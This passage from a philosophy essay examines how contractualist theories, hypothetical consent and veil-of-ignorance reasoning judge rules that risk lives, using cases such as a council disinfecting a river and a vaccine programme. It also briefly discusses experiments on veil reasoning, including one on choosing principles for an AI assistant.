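- if he fires at the 25 boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52
- if he fires at the last box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 = 9.62

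Firing at the last box now gives each of the 26 people better prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires you to let the villain kill whoever is inside.

This result depends on the number of hostages. With twenty people in the heavy boxes the two options are equal, with nineteen you should protect the person in the last box, and with twenty-one you should not. Yet adding hostages makes nobody's disfigurement worse. Rüger recalls C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels the combined pain. Contractualists refuse to add up small harms for the same reason, but here the ex ante view gives the same answer as adding them up, since 25 losses of half a point total 12.5 and a death counts as a loss of 10. Frick sometimes lets overall well-being correct the contractualist verdict, but here it supports the same verdict.

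When no one knows who will be killed, a killing that most people would forbid can also be in everyone's interest. Kowalczyk (2022) imagines three people in suitcases that someone has shuffled. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above. If toppling the third suitcase stops the trolley, it cuts each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three.

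A defender of the ex ante view can accept the result. Every hostage would ask you to choose the last box, and so would a guardian who cared only about that hostage. A utility of 9.5 for being disfigured means that a person would run a 5 percent risk of death to avoid it, and the risk here is under 4 percent. Protecting the person in the last box means disfiguring 25 people who would all have asked you not to. Rüger grants that the verdict plainly follows if prospects are what matters, and that his argument relies on contractualists finding the verdict dubious.

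Someone might object instead that the hostages don't really have equal chances, because one of them is already in the last box. Rüger answers that the identities of the thousand children were also fixed before the computer broke down. A defender who makes this objection must therefore also reject the vaccine with the lost names, which Frick's view permits.

The best reply is probably that verdicts about risk should change with the evidence. A doctor who learns that a patient is allergic to penicillin prescribes something else, although neither the drug nor the patient has changed. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks information is irrelevant. But the doctor who didn't know about the allergy had no reason to think the drug would kill anyone, whereas you know that firing at the last box will kill someone who is already inside, and that the others will escape unharmed. You don't know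 who that person is, but it's hard to see why you would need to know that to give their life its full weight.

### Counting only real chances

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, agrees with Rüger about missing names but keeps part of the ex ante view. Steuwer proposes discounting a complaint only by *objective chance*, which is a feature of the world, and never by our uncertainty about facts already settled.

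Two cases, adapted from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, show the difference. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen. The government can contain it in a way that makes Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, lose a leg, or it can release a dust cloud over California that will kill exactly one of 40 million people, the only one with a certain genetic predisposition. That person already exists and is certain to die if the cloud is released, so Steuwer counts their complaint in full, even though the risk to each Californian we could name looks negligible. Bob must therefore lose the leg. In the second case, an indeterministic roulette wheel picks the victim, so every Californian really has a one-in-40-million chance of dying. Nobody in California yet has a complaint as strong as Bob's, and the government may spare his leg.

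Steuwer's reason is that contractualism concerns what we could justify to each person, whether or not we can find them. Under contractualism, complaints already count even if nobody will ever voice them. A name or date of birth adds nothing to the complaint of "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", because that phrase refers to one person whatever happens next, whereas "the Californian whom the wheel will hit" could still turn out to be anyone. We can sort other descriptions the same way. Before a coin toss, "Ms Unlucky" does not yet refer to a particular woman, so Steuwer can allow the toss that Bovens wants to protect. "The hostage in the last box" and "a child whom the vaccine will fail" each refer to a particular person.

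Identifying people only by name can also hide a conflict between their interests that the decision-maker knows about. In another of Steuwer's cases, a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. The doctor knows that one treatment is better for the patient with one disease and worse for the patient with the other, but not who has which disease. It would be wrong for the doctor to treat the patients' interests as identical just because the diseases can't be matched to names.

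The proposal also explains why people object to dooming someone. Steuwer retells a story, which its source could not vouch for, about an Allied air base in the Second World War where only one pilot in four survived his missions. Sending half the pilots on one-way flights, with more bombs and less fuel, would have spared the other half and doubled the survival rate, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if nobody had known which planes carried the bombs. Choosing the pilots by lot wouldn't make the plan acceptable either, since the commanders would still have to send the losers to certain death after the draw.

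Suppose a gene determines who reacts to the disinfectant, while the infection strikes at random. If the council disinfects the river, each carrier can complain of certain death. If it leaves the river alone, no one can complain of more than an extra risk of 15 in a million. On this view, which compares complaints one at a time, the council should leave the water untreated, even though about ten more people will die each year. If some hidden weakness also determines whom the infection kills, then fifteen people have complaints as strong as those of the five carriers, and disinfecting again seems right. Steuwer accepts that the biological mechanism matters in this way, but would let a large enough number of statistical deaths override a doomed person's complaint, much as many people think the threat of catastrophe can override a right.

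A more basic worry is that ordinary risks may not involve chance. If physics is deterministic, the victims of next year's car crashes are as fixed as the carriers of the gene. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist and finds a moral theory less attractive if it depends on them. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. A precise enough account of the force on a coin might settle how it lands, but nobody can choose to flip a coin with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. We can only choose to flip it, and the history of the world described in terms of people and coins leaves the result open. Steuwer thinks road deaths and construction accidents are open in the same way, but lethal allergic reactions are not.

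The distinction is clear for coins and genes, but many deaths are harder to classify. A car's brake hose may have corroded long before the crash, and a builder may have had a weak heart before the fall. Steuwer needs to say which of these facts belong to the level at which people act, and a council will rarely have the evidence to apply the answer. Still, if the harm depends on something already true of the victim, such as a gene or an address, somebody could in principle find out who is in danger, whereas no test before a coin toss can identify who will lose it.

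### When a rule-maker has to look

Frick accepts that some ignorance is excusable. In a case that Rüger reports, a test could identify the children whom a vaccine will fail, but it would be very expensive. Frick thinks the doctors may vaccinate without the test and tell each child that the vaccine was very likely to help, given what they could learn about that child within justifiable limits on spending. This raises the question of where those limits lie.

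We can answer that question by comparing prospects when the information would help to protect someone. Suppose a blood test would reveal everyone with Ruth's gene, and the council could supply them with safe bottled water. This would cut each resident's risk from 20 in a million to 15. As with the charcoal filter, the council must also count whatever it gives up to pay for this. If giving that up adds less than 5 in a million to everyone's risk, every resident has better prospects if the council tests than if it disinfects without testing.

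The case is harder when the information would only reveal a conflict. Suppose the doctors can choose between the vaccine that paralyses a leg and the one whose victims' names were lost, and a free test would recover the names. If they must give every child the same vaccine, then on Frick's view they should choose the paralysing one as soon as they know the names. Every child's expected utility is therefore 8 if the doctors run the test and 9.99 if they don't, so beforehand it is in every child's interest that the doctors don't run it. If they could give the paralysing vaccine to the thousand and the other vaccine to everyone else, testing would raise each child's expected utility to 9.998, and the problem would disappear.

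So an appeal to prospects cannot by itself support a general duty to find out who is at risk. Frick's talk of justifiable limits suggests that a free test would be obligatory, but the argument from each child's interest counts against the test. This is less of a problem for Rüger and Steuwer, because on their views the thousand children have the same complaint whether or not anyone knows their names. The doctors therefore gain nothing by leaving the database broken.

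There are usually signs when a rule passes only because nobody checked who it would harm. Mahtani (2024), in *Names that contain multitudes*, advises policymakers to ask how else they could describe the people affected, and whether a different description would change the decision. For the disinfectant, the council could replace "residents" with "residents with kidney disease" or "babies fed on formula" and work out the risks again. It should also ask who already knows more than it does. The manufacturer may have records of earlier reactions, and if the council doesn't ask for them, it is avoiding information that someone already has.

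Another check is to imagine that a list of the victims' names will arrive tomorrow. If the council would then withdraw the disinfectant or send bottled water to the people on the list, its present defence relies on not having the list, and the council needs a good reason for not having tried to get it. Cost can be a good reason, and so can the lack of any test that would identify the victims.

Convenience is a common but bad reason to leave unknown who will be harmed. In a well-known experiment, people chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. They knew which choice paid them more and could find out for free whether it would hurt the stranger. Only 56 percent chose to find out, and everyone who didn't took the option that paid them more. As far as they knew, the two choices were equally good for the stranger on average, but they could have checked with one click.

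## Answer the people whom the rule harms

Ruth's brother can accept all the council's figures and still think the council wronged her. He agrees that the disinfectant cut her risk of death from 30 in a million to 20, and that no test could have identified her beforehand. But the councillors were more than 99 percent sure that it would kill somebody, and good odds would not help that person. He thinks they should have weighed the loss of a whole life when they voted, instead of only a 5-in-a-million chance of losing one.

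### The labourer who will find the mine

The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz made this objection in 1998 with a case that *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) retells. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. They will work so far apart that the mine will seriously injure exactly one of them. Only you can find and remove it, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so you will certainly catch pneumonia if you go. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

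If the pneumonia counts as 1 and the injury as 10, each labourer has an expected burden of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 when you stay in bed, and you have a burden of 1 when you go. *Ex ante contractualism* discounts each complaint by the improbability of the harm, so yours is the strongest and you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks the discount is a mistake, because you know from the start that the mine will injure someone, and you would learn nothing about how bad the injury is by learning that person's name. *Ex post contractualism* counts a foreseeable harm in full, even when no one knows who will suffer it. The injured labourer's complaint is then ten times as strong as yours, and you should clear the mine.

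Adding up the labourers' risks would give the same answer, since 100 × 0.1 = 10. But Reibetanz compares only two people, you and the labourer who will find the mine, so someone who refuses to add up different people's losses can accept the argument.

Reibetanz counts the harm in full only when somebody is certain to suffer it. Otherwise, as Fried reports, the complaint shrinks in proportion to the chance that the person complaining will suffer the harm. The complaint therefore jumps when the harm becomes certain. If there is a 99 percent chance that the field contains a mine, each labourer's complaint is 0.099, but if the mine is certain to be there, one labourer has a complaint of 10. Fried objects that nothing outside a thought experiment is certain, since even a loaded gun can misfire. The disinfectant has a small chance of killing nobody, so Ruth's complaint about it would count as 5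 millionths of a death after all.

A defender could smooth out the jump by discounting the victim's complaint only by the chance that there will be a victim. Ruth's complaint would then keep more than 99 percent of its strength. But its strength would depend on how many other people drank the water, because treating Ruth's supply alone would almost certainly have killed nobody.

Frick makes a similar point about the vaccine that gives each child a 0.1 percent risk of death. He thinks that if Clara is the only patient and she dies, she has no complaint. A child who dies in a programme for a million children faced the same odds. It was nearly certain that somebody would die, but that is a fact about other people and gives the child no further reason to object. According to Suikkanen, Frick therefore suspects that defenders of the ex post view add up complaints across possible outcomes, even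 though they refuse to add them up within any one outcome.

Sune Holm, another philosopher who defends the ex post view, replies by distinguishing the decision from the act. Perhaps Clara has a full complaint if she dies. In that case, the doctor's decision was sensible because her death was very unlikely, but giving her the vaccine turned out to be wrong. With a million children, the doctors can foresee that the vaccine will kill some of them, so they should decide against it. Each complaint still rests on that child's own death, and the number of children affects only what the doctors can foresee.

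Holm's reply answers Frick's point, but it means that Clara's doctor wronged her through bad luck alone. On the ex post view, the wrongness of an act depends on its consequences, which *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* describes as a paradox. People sometimes talk this way, as when a careful driver who has killed a child says that she did something terrible, but most of us would tell her that she did nothing wrong.

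### Would anything be allowed?

The usual reply to Reibetanz is that counting every foreseeable death in full would forbid most of what people do. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, argued that contractualism would stay exceedingly demanding in any world we could practically bring about, whereas a plausible utilitarianism would be much less demanding if the world were better. However rich and peaceful the world became, a few people would still die because others drive or fly. James raised the same difficulty for the ex post view, and Fried uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for the result, in which someone can veto virtually every action.

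Scanlon saw the problem in 1998. In one of his examples, as Fried describes it, a broadcaster wants to build new transmission towers to give viewers a better picture, and some of the builders will probably be seriously injured. Scanlon thinks the work may go ahead if the broadcaster takes adequate precautions, but it's hard to say what counts as adequate. The broadcaster will never build the towers if it must take every precaution that would prevent a serious injury. But if it may stop when safety becomes too expensive, it seems to be weighing many viewers' small benefits against one builder's injury, which contractualists wanted to avoid.

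The charge does not apply to every rule that kills. Ruth's complaint against the disinfectant is only as strong as an infection victim's would be against untreated water, so contractualists need a tie-breaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one for a rescuer who can save either five people or one. If the rescuer tosses a coin, any of the five can object that her presence made no difference, because a coin toss would also have been right with one person on each side. By the same reasoning, the council should choose the disinfectant, because fewer people would die and so have the strongest complaint, about twenty instead of thirty.

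So the council can agree with Ruth's brother that her death counts in full and still defend its vote. He would have a much stronger case against the vote if the chemical had only improved the water's taste.

Defenders of the ex post view can extend this answer to some useful activities. Suikkanen, drawing on Holm and James, points out that activities such as aviation also save lives. If banning road traffic would stop ambulances and food deliveries, the ban would kill people too, and Bob the pedestrian would no longer have the only complaint about a death. But this argument defends only traffic as a whole. A city could ban pleasure drives and still allow ambulances, and it's much harder to identify anyone who would die because of that ban.

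### Scanlon's change of view

Scanlon initially held a view like Reibetanz's. In 1982, in a passage that Fried quotes, he argued that a principle is not necessarily acceptable just because a self-interested person would choose it if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's position. If the principle left some people extremely badly off, and an alternative would leave nobody nearly as badly off, those people would seem to have reasonable grounds to complain.

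His 1998 book kept this view. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon worried that judging rules beforehand might permit a rule under which officials choose a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Everyone might expect to gain from the resulting knowledge, and each person would be unlikely to be chosen.

By 2013 he had changed his mind. Suikkanen counts him as a supporter of the ex ante view from then on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more cautiously places him with most contractualists, who now prefer either that view or a mixture of the two.

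Scanlon's recent work uses a form of argument that fits the change, although he is discussing what we must give to others, not risk. He imagines a rule that lets people demand organs, under which each person might be a donor or a recipient. A recipient would keep the new organ only until someone else needed it more, so the entitlement is worth less than it looks. Scanlon asks what living under the rule would be like for one person, given the positions that person might occupy, whereas Ruth's brother starts from the position she did occupy.

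### What a fully informed guardian would say

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reach a conclusion close to the brother's without using contractualism. In their main example, Teresa must again give Adam and Bill the same medicine, either the one that impairs both boys' sight equally or the one that favours one boy at the other's expense. This time she doesn't know which boy the second medicine would favour.

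| | If the risky medicine would favour Adam | If it would favour Bill | Each boy's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

The ex ante Pareto principle requires the risky medicine, since each boy expects (1 + 0.65) ÷ 2 = 0.825, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the equal medicine. They assume that if she knew whether the risky medicine would favour Adam or Bill, she ought to choose the equal one for the other boy's sake. They also hold that if you know you would rightly prefer one option however the facts turned out, you should prefer it now. They call this the Principle of Full Information. Since Teresa would choose the equal medicine whatever she learned, she should choose it before she learns anything.

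They support the principle by appealing to a guardian's purpose, which is to represent the boy's interests. A guardian who knows only the odds would ask for the risky medicine, but could represent those interests better with more information. Teresa has no fully informed guardians to consult, but she can still work out that one of them would object to the risky medicine and that she would take his side.

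The result depends on the assumption about equality. The risky medicine produces a total utility of 1.65 whichever boy it favours, compared with 1.6 for the equal one, so someone who simply added up utilities would choose it even with full information. A contractualist who measured complaints only by the size of the loss would also choose the risky medicine, because the unlucky boy loses 0.15 if Teresa chooses it and the other boy loses 0.2 if she doesn't.

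Teresa has to give extra weight to helping whoever would be worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume she is right to do so, though they don't claim every tiny gain to the worst off outweighs a larger gain to someone else. Contractualists could accept this assumption. Scanlon is inclined to agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that a person's reason to want relief from pain, or more years of life, can depend on how badly off they would be without it.

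Defenders of the ex ante Pareto principle can avoid Harsanyi's theorem by not ranking society's options by expected utility, but they can't avoid this argument that way. The Principle of Full Information is a weaker requirement than expected utility, yet together with the assumption about equality it rules out the risky medicine. Defenders must therefore reject the Principle of Full Information, reject the assumption about equality, or count the boys' chances as part of what happens to them.

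Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that the chances themselves may matter. Some people value equal chances only because they prevent favouritism, which is not a concern here because Teresa has no favourites. Others think that an equal chance is itself a fair share of something. They would describe the unlucky boy's full outcome as "0.65, after a fair chance of full sight", and Teresa might think it better to have one boy in that position and one with full sight than to have both at 0.8. She would then choose the risky medicine, even if she knew which boy would lose.

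The argument does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the risky medicine in one case and the safe one in the other if she had full information, so she could not know in advance which she would choose. She could reasonably go by his expected utility. The same is true when everyone's outcomes rise and fall together, for instance if the risky medicine would leave either both boys at 1 or both at 0.65. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also accept that if both patients have engaged someone to pursue their expected interests, that person may have good reason to do so.

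They think public officials are only partly in that position. In the mammogram case, they imagine the health service spending money on training and equipment to reduce false alarms, until screening is no longer a bad bet for the women who have it. The money comes from services that modestly benefit every woman, so the change slightly worsens each woman's prospects overall, but it prevents many early deaths. Since officials are also responsible for how health is distributed, they might have reason to choose it even though no woman would choose it for herself beforehand.

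The argument doesn't count against disinfecting the river. If the council could list everyone who would die with the disinfectant and everyone who would die without it, the second list would almost always be longer. Everyone on either list would be equally badly off, so concern for the worst off favours the disinfectant.

Vaccine 2 does much worse. It will kill about a thousand children to save the others from a paralysed leg, and Frick would not accept that exchange if he knew the thousand children's names. Strictly speaking, the Principle of Full Information doesn't apply, because every child might survive, and then vaccine 2 would be the better choice. That is so unlikely that it would be strange if the mere possibility justified the vaccine. But if we ignore some possibilities because they are unlikely, we have to decide how unlikely they must be. Many real rules have a fair chance of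 killing nobody, and the argument gives much less guidance about those.

### Counting the risk as well as the death

Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view without accepting its verdict on the vaccine. He borrows an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's life. Smith can object to being exposed to a serious risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and if it does, he can also object to being shot. Suikkanen concludes that a person's complaint should include both the harm they suffered, counted in full, and the risk they lived under. This doesn't combine the burdens of different people, because both burdens fall on Smith.

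Under the proposal, Ruth's complaint is very slightly weaker than that of someone who dies from the untreated water. Both lose their lives, but Ruth ran a risk of 20 in a million and the other person ran a risk of 30 in a million. The council can therefore justify the disinfectant without counting how many people are on each side.

In the vaccine case, Suikkanen compares Ben, who is left with a paralysed leg by vaccine 1, with Stephen, who dies because vaccine 2 fails to protect him. Stephen suffers the greater harm, but Ben lived under a rule that was certain to harm him, while Stephen ran only a 0.1 percent risk. If complaints about risk are strong enough, Ben's total complaint is greater, and the doctors may choose vaccine 2.

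Complaints about risk would have to be very strong for Ben's total complaint to exceed Stephen's. If death has a weight of 10, the paralysed leg has a weight of 2, and a complaint about risk is *k* times the expected burden, then Ben's total is 2 + 2*k* and Stephen's is 10 + 0.01*k*. Ben's is greater only if *k* is more than about 4. If the paralysed leg has a weight of only 0.1, which still makes Vaccine 2 the better prospect for each child, *k* must be more than 110. But with *k* at 110, Smith's complaint about a one-in-six risk of death would be about eighteen times as strong as his complaint about being killed.

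Suikkanen doesn't commit himself to this formula, and another one might avoid such results. He argues that for any plausible view about when a larger group should take priority, some way of weighting risks will match it. That protects the proposal from counterexamples, but then we have to know the right answers before we can choose the weights.

His main reason for preferring it to the ex ante view comes from another of Frick's cases. A miner called Gareth is trapped in a collapsed shaft. The available money can either rescue him or make the mine safer, cutting every other miner's risk of death from 3 percent to 1 percent. With 100 other miners, the safety work would save two lives on average, and Frick thinks we should rescue Gareth. With a million, it would save 20,000, and Frick thinks we should not. On the ex ante view, we should rescue Gareth however many miners there are, because his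 near-certain death outweighs an extra risk of 2 percentage points for any one miner. Frick therefore has to use reasons from outside contractualism to justify not rescuing Gareth when there are a million others.

Suikkanen thinks contractualism can explain both verdicts. Gareth can complain that he dies and that he could not rely on others to help him, so his complaint is stronger than that of a miner who dies in an ordinary accident. But if a society always paid for rescues, even at the cost of precautions that would save tens of thousands, everyone in it would live with serious risks. Someone who died in an accident there could also complain about having lived with those risks, and their complaint would then outweigh Gareth's.

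Suikkanen's argument is ingenious, but a miner's own risk is 3 percent in both the small mine and the large one. The number of miners makes a difference only because Suikkanen considers the average risk to everyone who lives under the general rule. A critic could fairly say that using this average makes the number of people matter again.

### Where the disagreement stands

Contractualists have not settled the question. Rüger's 2025 survey, *Contractualism and Risk*, still presents the ex ante and ex post views as the two main opposing approaches and sets out the main objections to each. The ex ante view has gained the most support since Scanlon's book, but *Can Contractualism Be Saved?* argues that the view has problems as serious as those it solves and works only in a few stylised cases that rarely arise in ordinary life.

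Other positions fall in between. Steuwer, for example, proposes discounting complaints only for real chance. Lenman lets the victim complain afterwards, but only about the other person's action as it looked to that person at the time, so an unlikely harm still counts for less.

When a rule prevents more deaths than it causes and everyone runs the same risks, the ex ante view supports it, and the ex post view usually can too. The two views disagree when a rule causes a few deaths to spare many people something less bad than death. A council defending such a rule should expect the bereaved to have serious philosophical arguments on their side.

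### What the council can tell Ruth's family

Scanlon thinks that when someone complains, we should be able to tell them we took their reasons "just as seriously as anyone else's". The council could say this to Ruth's brother in a different way under each view, and some of what it could truthfully say about the disinfectant would be false about the vaccine.

On the ex ante view, the council can tell him that, given everything it knew, the disinfectant gave Ruth the best chance of surviving the year. That is true only if the council had no better option, such as the charcoal filter, and had not avoided finding out who was at risk. It can't tell him that nobody foresaw a death. Frick's doctors could give the same answer to the parents of a child whom vaccine 2 failed to save.

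On the ex post view, Ruth's odds are irrelevant. The council would say that it counted her death as a whole death, and that if it had left the river alone, more families would have had the same complaint. This answer is colder, but it doesn't ask her brother to care about odds that didn't save her. The doctors can't give the child's parents this answer, because the alternative was a paralysed leg. Holm's version would have the doctors admit that they wronged the child and that they should have known they would wrong someone.

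Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument suggests a reply that is harder for the council to give: "If we had known every name, and our only choices were still to treat the whole river or leave it, we would have done the same." Councillors who can say this honestly are not relying on not knowing the names, but few doctors could say it about vaccine 2.

On Suikkanen's view, the council could add that the people who would have died without the disinfectant stood to lose as much as Ruth did, and would have lived with a greater risk beforehand. On Steuwer's view, the council would first have to find out how she died. If a gene made her reaction certain, the council could not truthfully tell her brother that she had a good chance.

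A defender may ask whether good odds were worth something to the person the rule harmed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that an equal chance might make a bad outcome less unfair, but they deny that it compensates the person who loses, because an unrealized chance of a good outcome does not add to that person's well-being.

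## Decide what hypothetical consent adds

The council might also tell Ruth's brother that she would have agreed to the disinfectant if anyone had asked her. This sounds stronger than another remark about her odds, because real agreement changes what other people may do to us. A boxer who agrees to a match can't complain of assault when the opponent lands a punch. But Ruth didn't agree to the disinfectant, so the council has to explain why it matters that she would have.

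### The losing lottery ticket

The best-known attempt to explain it is Posner (1980), *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law*, which defends the view that courts should choose efficient rules, roughly those whose winners gain more than their losers lose. Posner answered critics who asked about the losers by arguing that many of them had consented. In his view, someone who buys a lottery ticket and doesn't win has agreed to that result, so long as nobody cheated or forced them, because they paid for a chance of winning and knew they might lose. He thought the same of a business owner ruined by a rival, because the hope of higher profits made the risk worth taking.

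Posner then extended the argument to rules that nobody had actually agreed to. Strict liability makes drivers pay for any injury they cause, while a negligence rule makes them pay only if they were careless, so people injured by a careful driver must rely on their own insurance. Suppose liability and accident insurance together cost each driver $600 a year under strict liability and $550 under negligence. Every driver is then better off beforehand under the negligence rule, including those who will later be hurt and get nothing from the driver who hit them. In Posner's view, they have in effect agreed to that outcome.

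The ticket buyer actually paid for a ticket, though, while the injured driver merely stood to gain from the rule. Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, replied that having an interest in a rule is not the same as consenting to it, and people are usually entitled to turn down what would be good for them. Writing about Rawls, Dworkin had already said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, makes the same point by noting that a thirsty person without water isn't helped by the fact that there would have been some under other conditions.

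The legal philosopher Jules Coleman made a different objection, which Craswell recounts in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*. Posner had justified efficient rules both by their efficiency and by the consent that rational people would give to them. Coleman replied that the consent adds nothing to the efficiency if it is entirely imaginary and the only evidence for it is that the rule is efficient. This persuaded Craswell "completely", and from then on he assessed the efficiency of rules directly, without mentioning what people would have agreed to. The council's argument has the defect Coleman identified. The council reasons that because the disinfectant cut Ruth's risk, a rational person in her place would have agreed, and so she would have agreed. Her brother already accepts that the disinfectant cut her risk, and the rest of the argument gives him no new reason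 to accept the vote.

Craswell also distinguishes legal rules that apply only to people who have made a contract from rules that apply to strangers, and the lottery comparison does hold for the first kind. Suppose a new rule about botched building work costs a builder $300 per house and is worth $500 to the customer. The builder can ask for $400 more before signing, and both come out $100 ahead. A builder who dislikes the new terms can also refuse the job. People who breathe a factory's smoke can't negotiate a price with its owner before a rule takes effect. Ruth was in their position, because she couldn't bargain over the disinfectant or opt out of the city's water, whereas the ticket buyer could have chosen not to buy.

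### What the imagined person knows

The council could avoid Coleman's objection by asking what Ruth herself would have said, instead of inferring her answer from her interests. That answer depends on how much we imagine she knows when asked.

We could leave her with the beliefs she actually had in the week of the vote. But if she had read a leaflet falsely claiming that the chemical causes infertility, she would have said no because of it.

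Giving her full knowledge could correct such mistakes, but if that includes knowing that the disinfectant will kill her, she will refuse. If everyone had such knowledge, somebody would veto almost any rule that kills someone. The council therefore has to give her only the evidence it used to work out her prospects.

Or we could take knowledge away, as Rawls does with his *veil of ignorance*, behind which Ruth would not know her age, health or religion. Her objection to treated water would disappear because she wouldn't know she had it.

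A council that can freely choose the conditions of hypothetical consent can get whichever answer it wants. Enoch offers a test for when changing the conditions is legitimate. We ask why a person's actual consent matters in this case, and then whether the imagined consent serves the same purpose. Correcting the leaflet passes the test, because part of the reason to ask Ruth is to let her live by her own values, and a false belief about infertility gets in the way. Hiding her religion from her fails, because it removes one of the values we wanted her to live by.

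When we imagine asking also matters. Suppose Ruth would have agreed in January, but in February a doctor tells her that she has the gene for the fatal reaction. In March the council can't justify adding the chemical by telling her that she would have said yes in January. Even if agreeing then would have been sensible, she never agreed, so she has no promise to keep.

### Harsanyi's veil and Rawls's

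The two most influential versions of the veil hide the same facts but give the chooser different information about the odds. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. He argued that a rational person in that position would pick the rule with the highest average utility, which is much the same conclusion as that of his theorem about weighted sums. Rawls's choosers don't know how likely they are to end up rich or poor, healthy or sick, and their choice is permanent. Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst position, first by securing equal basic liberties for everyone and then by allowing only those economic inequalities that benefit the worst off.

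Harsanyi's veil adds nothing in the case of the original disinfectant, because everyone has the same prospects and Ruth's calculation is the same whether or not she knows who she is. The veil matters when people's prospects differ. Suppose the council is considering a stronger chemical that almost wipes out the infection but is dangerous to residents with kidney disease, who know they have it.

| | Risk of death if the river is untreated, per million | Risk with the stronger chemical, per million |
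|---|---|---|
| 990,000 residents with healthy kidneys | 30 | 10 |
| 10,000 residents with kidney disease | 30 | 510 |
| Someone with an equal chance of being any resident | 30 | 15 |

Harsanyi's chooser has a 99 percent chance of healthy kidneys and a 1 percent chance of kidney disease, so the chooser's risk with the chemical is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 510 = 15 in a million. That is half of what it was, so the chooser accepts the chemical. But every resident with kidney disease now runs seventeen times the risk they ran before. If one of them objects, the council can truthfully say that she would have agreed behind the veil. She can reply that she never had a 99 percent chance of healthy kidneys. That figure is the share of residents with healthy kidneys, and the argument from the veil treats it as her own chance.

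Rawls's chooser can't use the 1 percent. If the positions compared are those of the two groups, the worst one has a risk of 510 in a million with the chemical and 30 without it, so the chooser rejects the chemical. If the positions include being one of the people who die, the worst is equally bad either way, and the chooser has no reason to prefer either option. Rawls compared the prospects of broad social groups for things like income and opportunity, so his theory wasn't designed to settle this question.

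Harsanyi thought that attending only to the worst case was irrational. In his example, someone with a dull, badly paid job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago, but has to fly there to take it. The worst result of flying is death in a crash, so a person who looked only at the worst case would stay in New York, however safe the plane was. Rawls answered that he had meant this reasoning for the basic institutions of a society, not for small-scale choices such as how a doctor should treat patients. That is a fair answer to Harsanyi, but it also means that an official can't defend a vaccine or a water treatment simply by reporting what Rawls's choosers would say.

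### What people choose when they try it

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested versions of the exercise in seven experiments with 6,261 participants, reported in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. One experiment used the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Some participants first considered what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people. When they then judged the ordinary version of the case, without imagining themselves as any of the six, they were more likely to approve of the push than participants who had not done the exercise.

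The exercise had the same effect on people's judgments about a medical dilemma and a policy for driverless cars, and on a real donation, where it led more people to choose the charity that would do more good. Further experiments ruled out some other explanations, such as practice with probabilities or a general habit of taking other people's perspective.

The results of a harvesting game in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) seem to point the other way. In five studies with 2,508 participants in total, each person belonged to a group whose members gathered wood from separate fields, some with many trees and some with few. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant, which could either raise the group's total harvest by working mostly in the dense fields or help whoever was worst off. Those who didn't know which field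 they would get chose to help the worst off more often than those who knew. They also explained their choices more often in terms of fairness, and neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics accounted for the difference.

The two results are compatible. On the footbridge somebody dies whatever happens, so concern for the worst off doesn't clearly favour either option, and the number of deaths is the obvious remaining basis for choosing. In the harvesting game the assistant could make the worst-off player better off, but this would lower the total. The stakes also differ, since a sparse field costs a participant a little money. Neither set of experiments shows that the veil makes people into followers of Harsanyi or of Rawls.

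Later work extends both lines of research. Huang and other colleagues (2021) asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, whether a scarce ventilator should go to a younger patient or to an older one who had arrived first. Older participants mostly opposed favouring the younger patient, but mostly supported it when they imagined not knowing their own age. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems estimate the agreements people would reach, using quicker methods where real negotiation would be too slow or expensive.

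If older people in the ventilator experiment change their answer when they stop thinking about their own age, self-interest was probably shaping their first answer. A councillor with healthy kidneys might notice a similar bias by imagining having kidney disease. But nobody in these experiments consented on behalf of anyone else. Participants disagreed behind the veil, so an official can't tell each person affected "you would have chosen this". Even if they had all agreed, that would show only that a fair-minded person can favour the stronger chemical, not that a resident with kidney disease gains by it.

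Weidinger and colleagues found something closer to real agreement. When participants learned which field they had and could choose again with their own earnings in mind, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their choice. A player with a dense field who still wants the assistant to help somebody else has accepted the principle knowing they will earn less. That acceptance carries moral weight, but only for the people who gave it, and we can infer little from it about what they would accept if their lives were at stake.

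### Commitments that are a person's own

So far hypothetical consent has added very little. Enoch thinks it can add something, and he begins from a generalised form of Coleman's objection. Suppose a doctor may give an unconscious woman a blood transfusion because she would have agreed to it. She would have agreed for her own reasons, such as wanting to live. It seems to follow that those reasons justify the transfusion by themselves and that we can leave out her imagined agreement.

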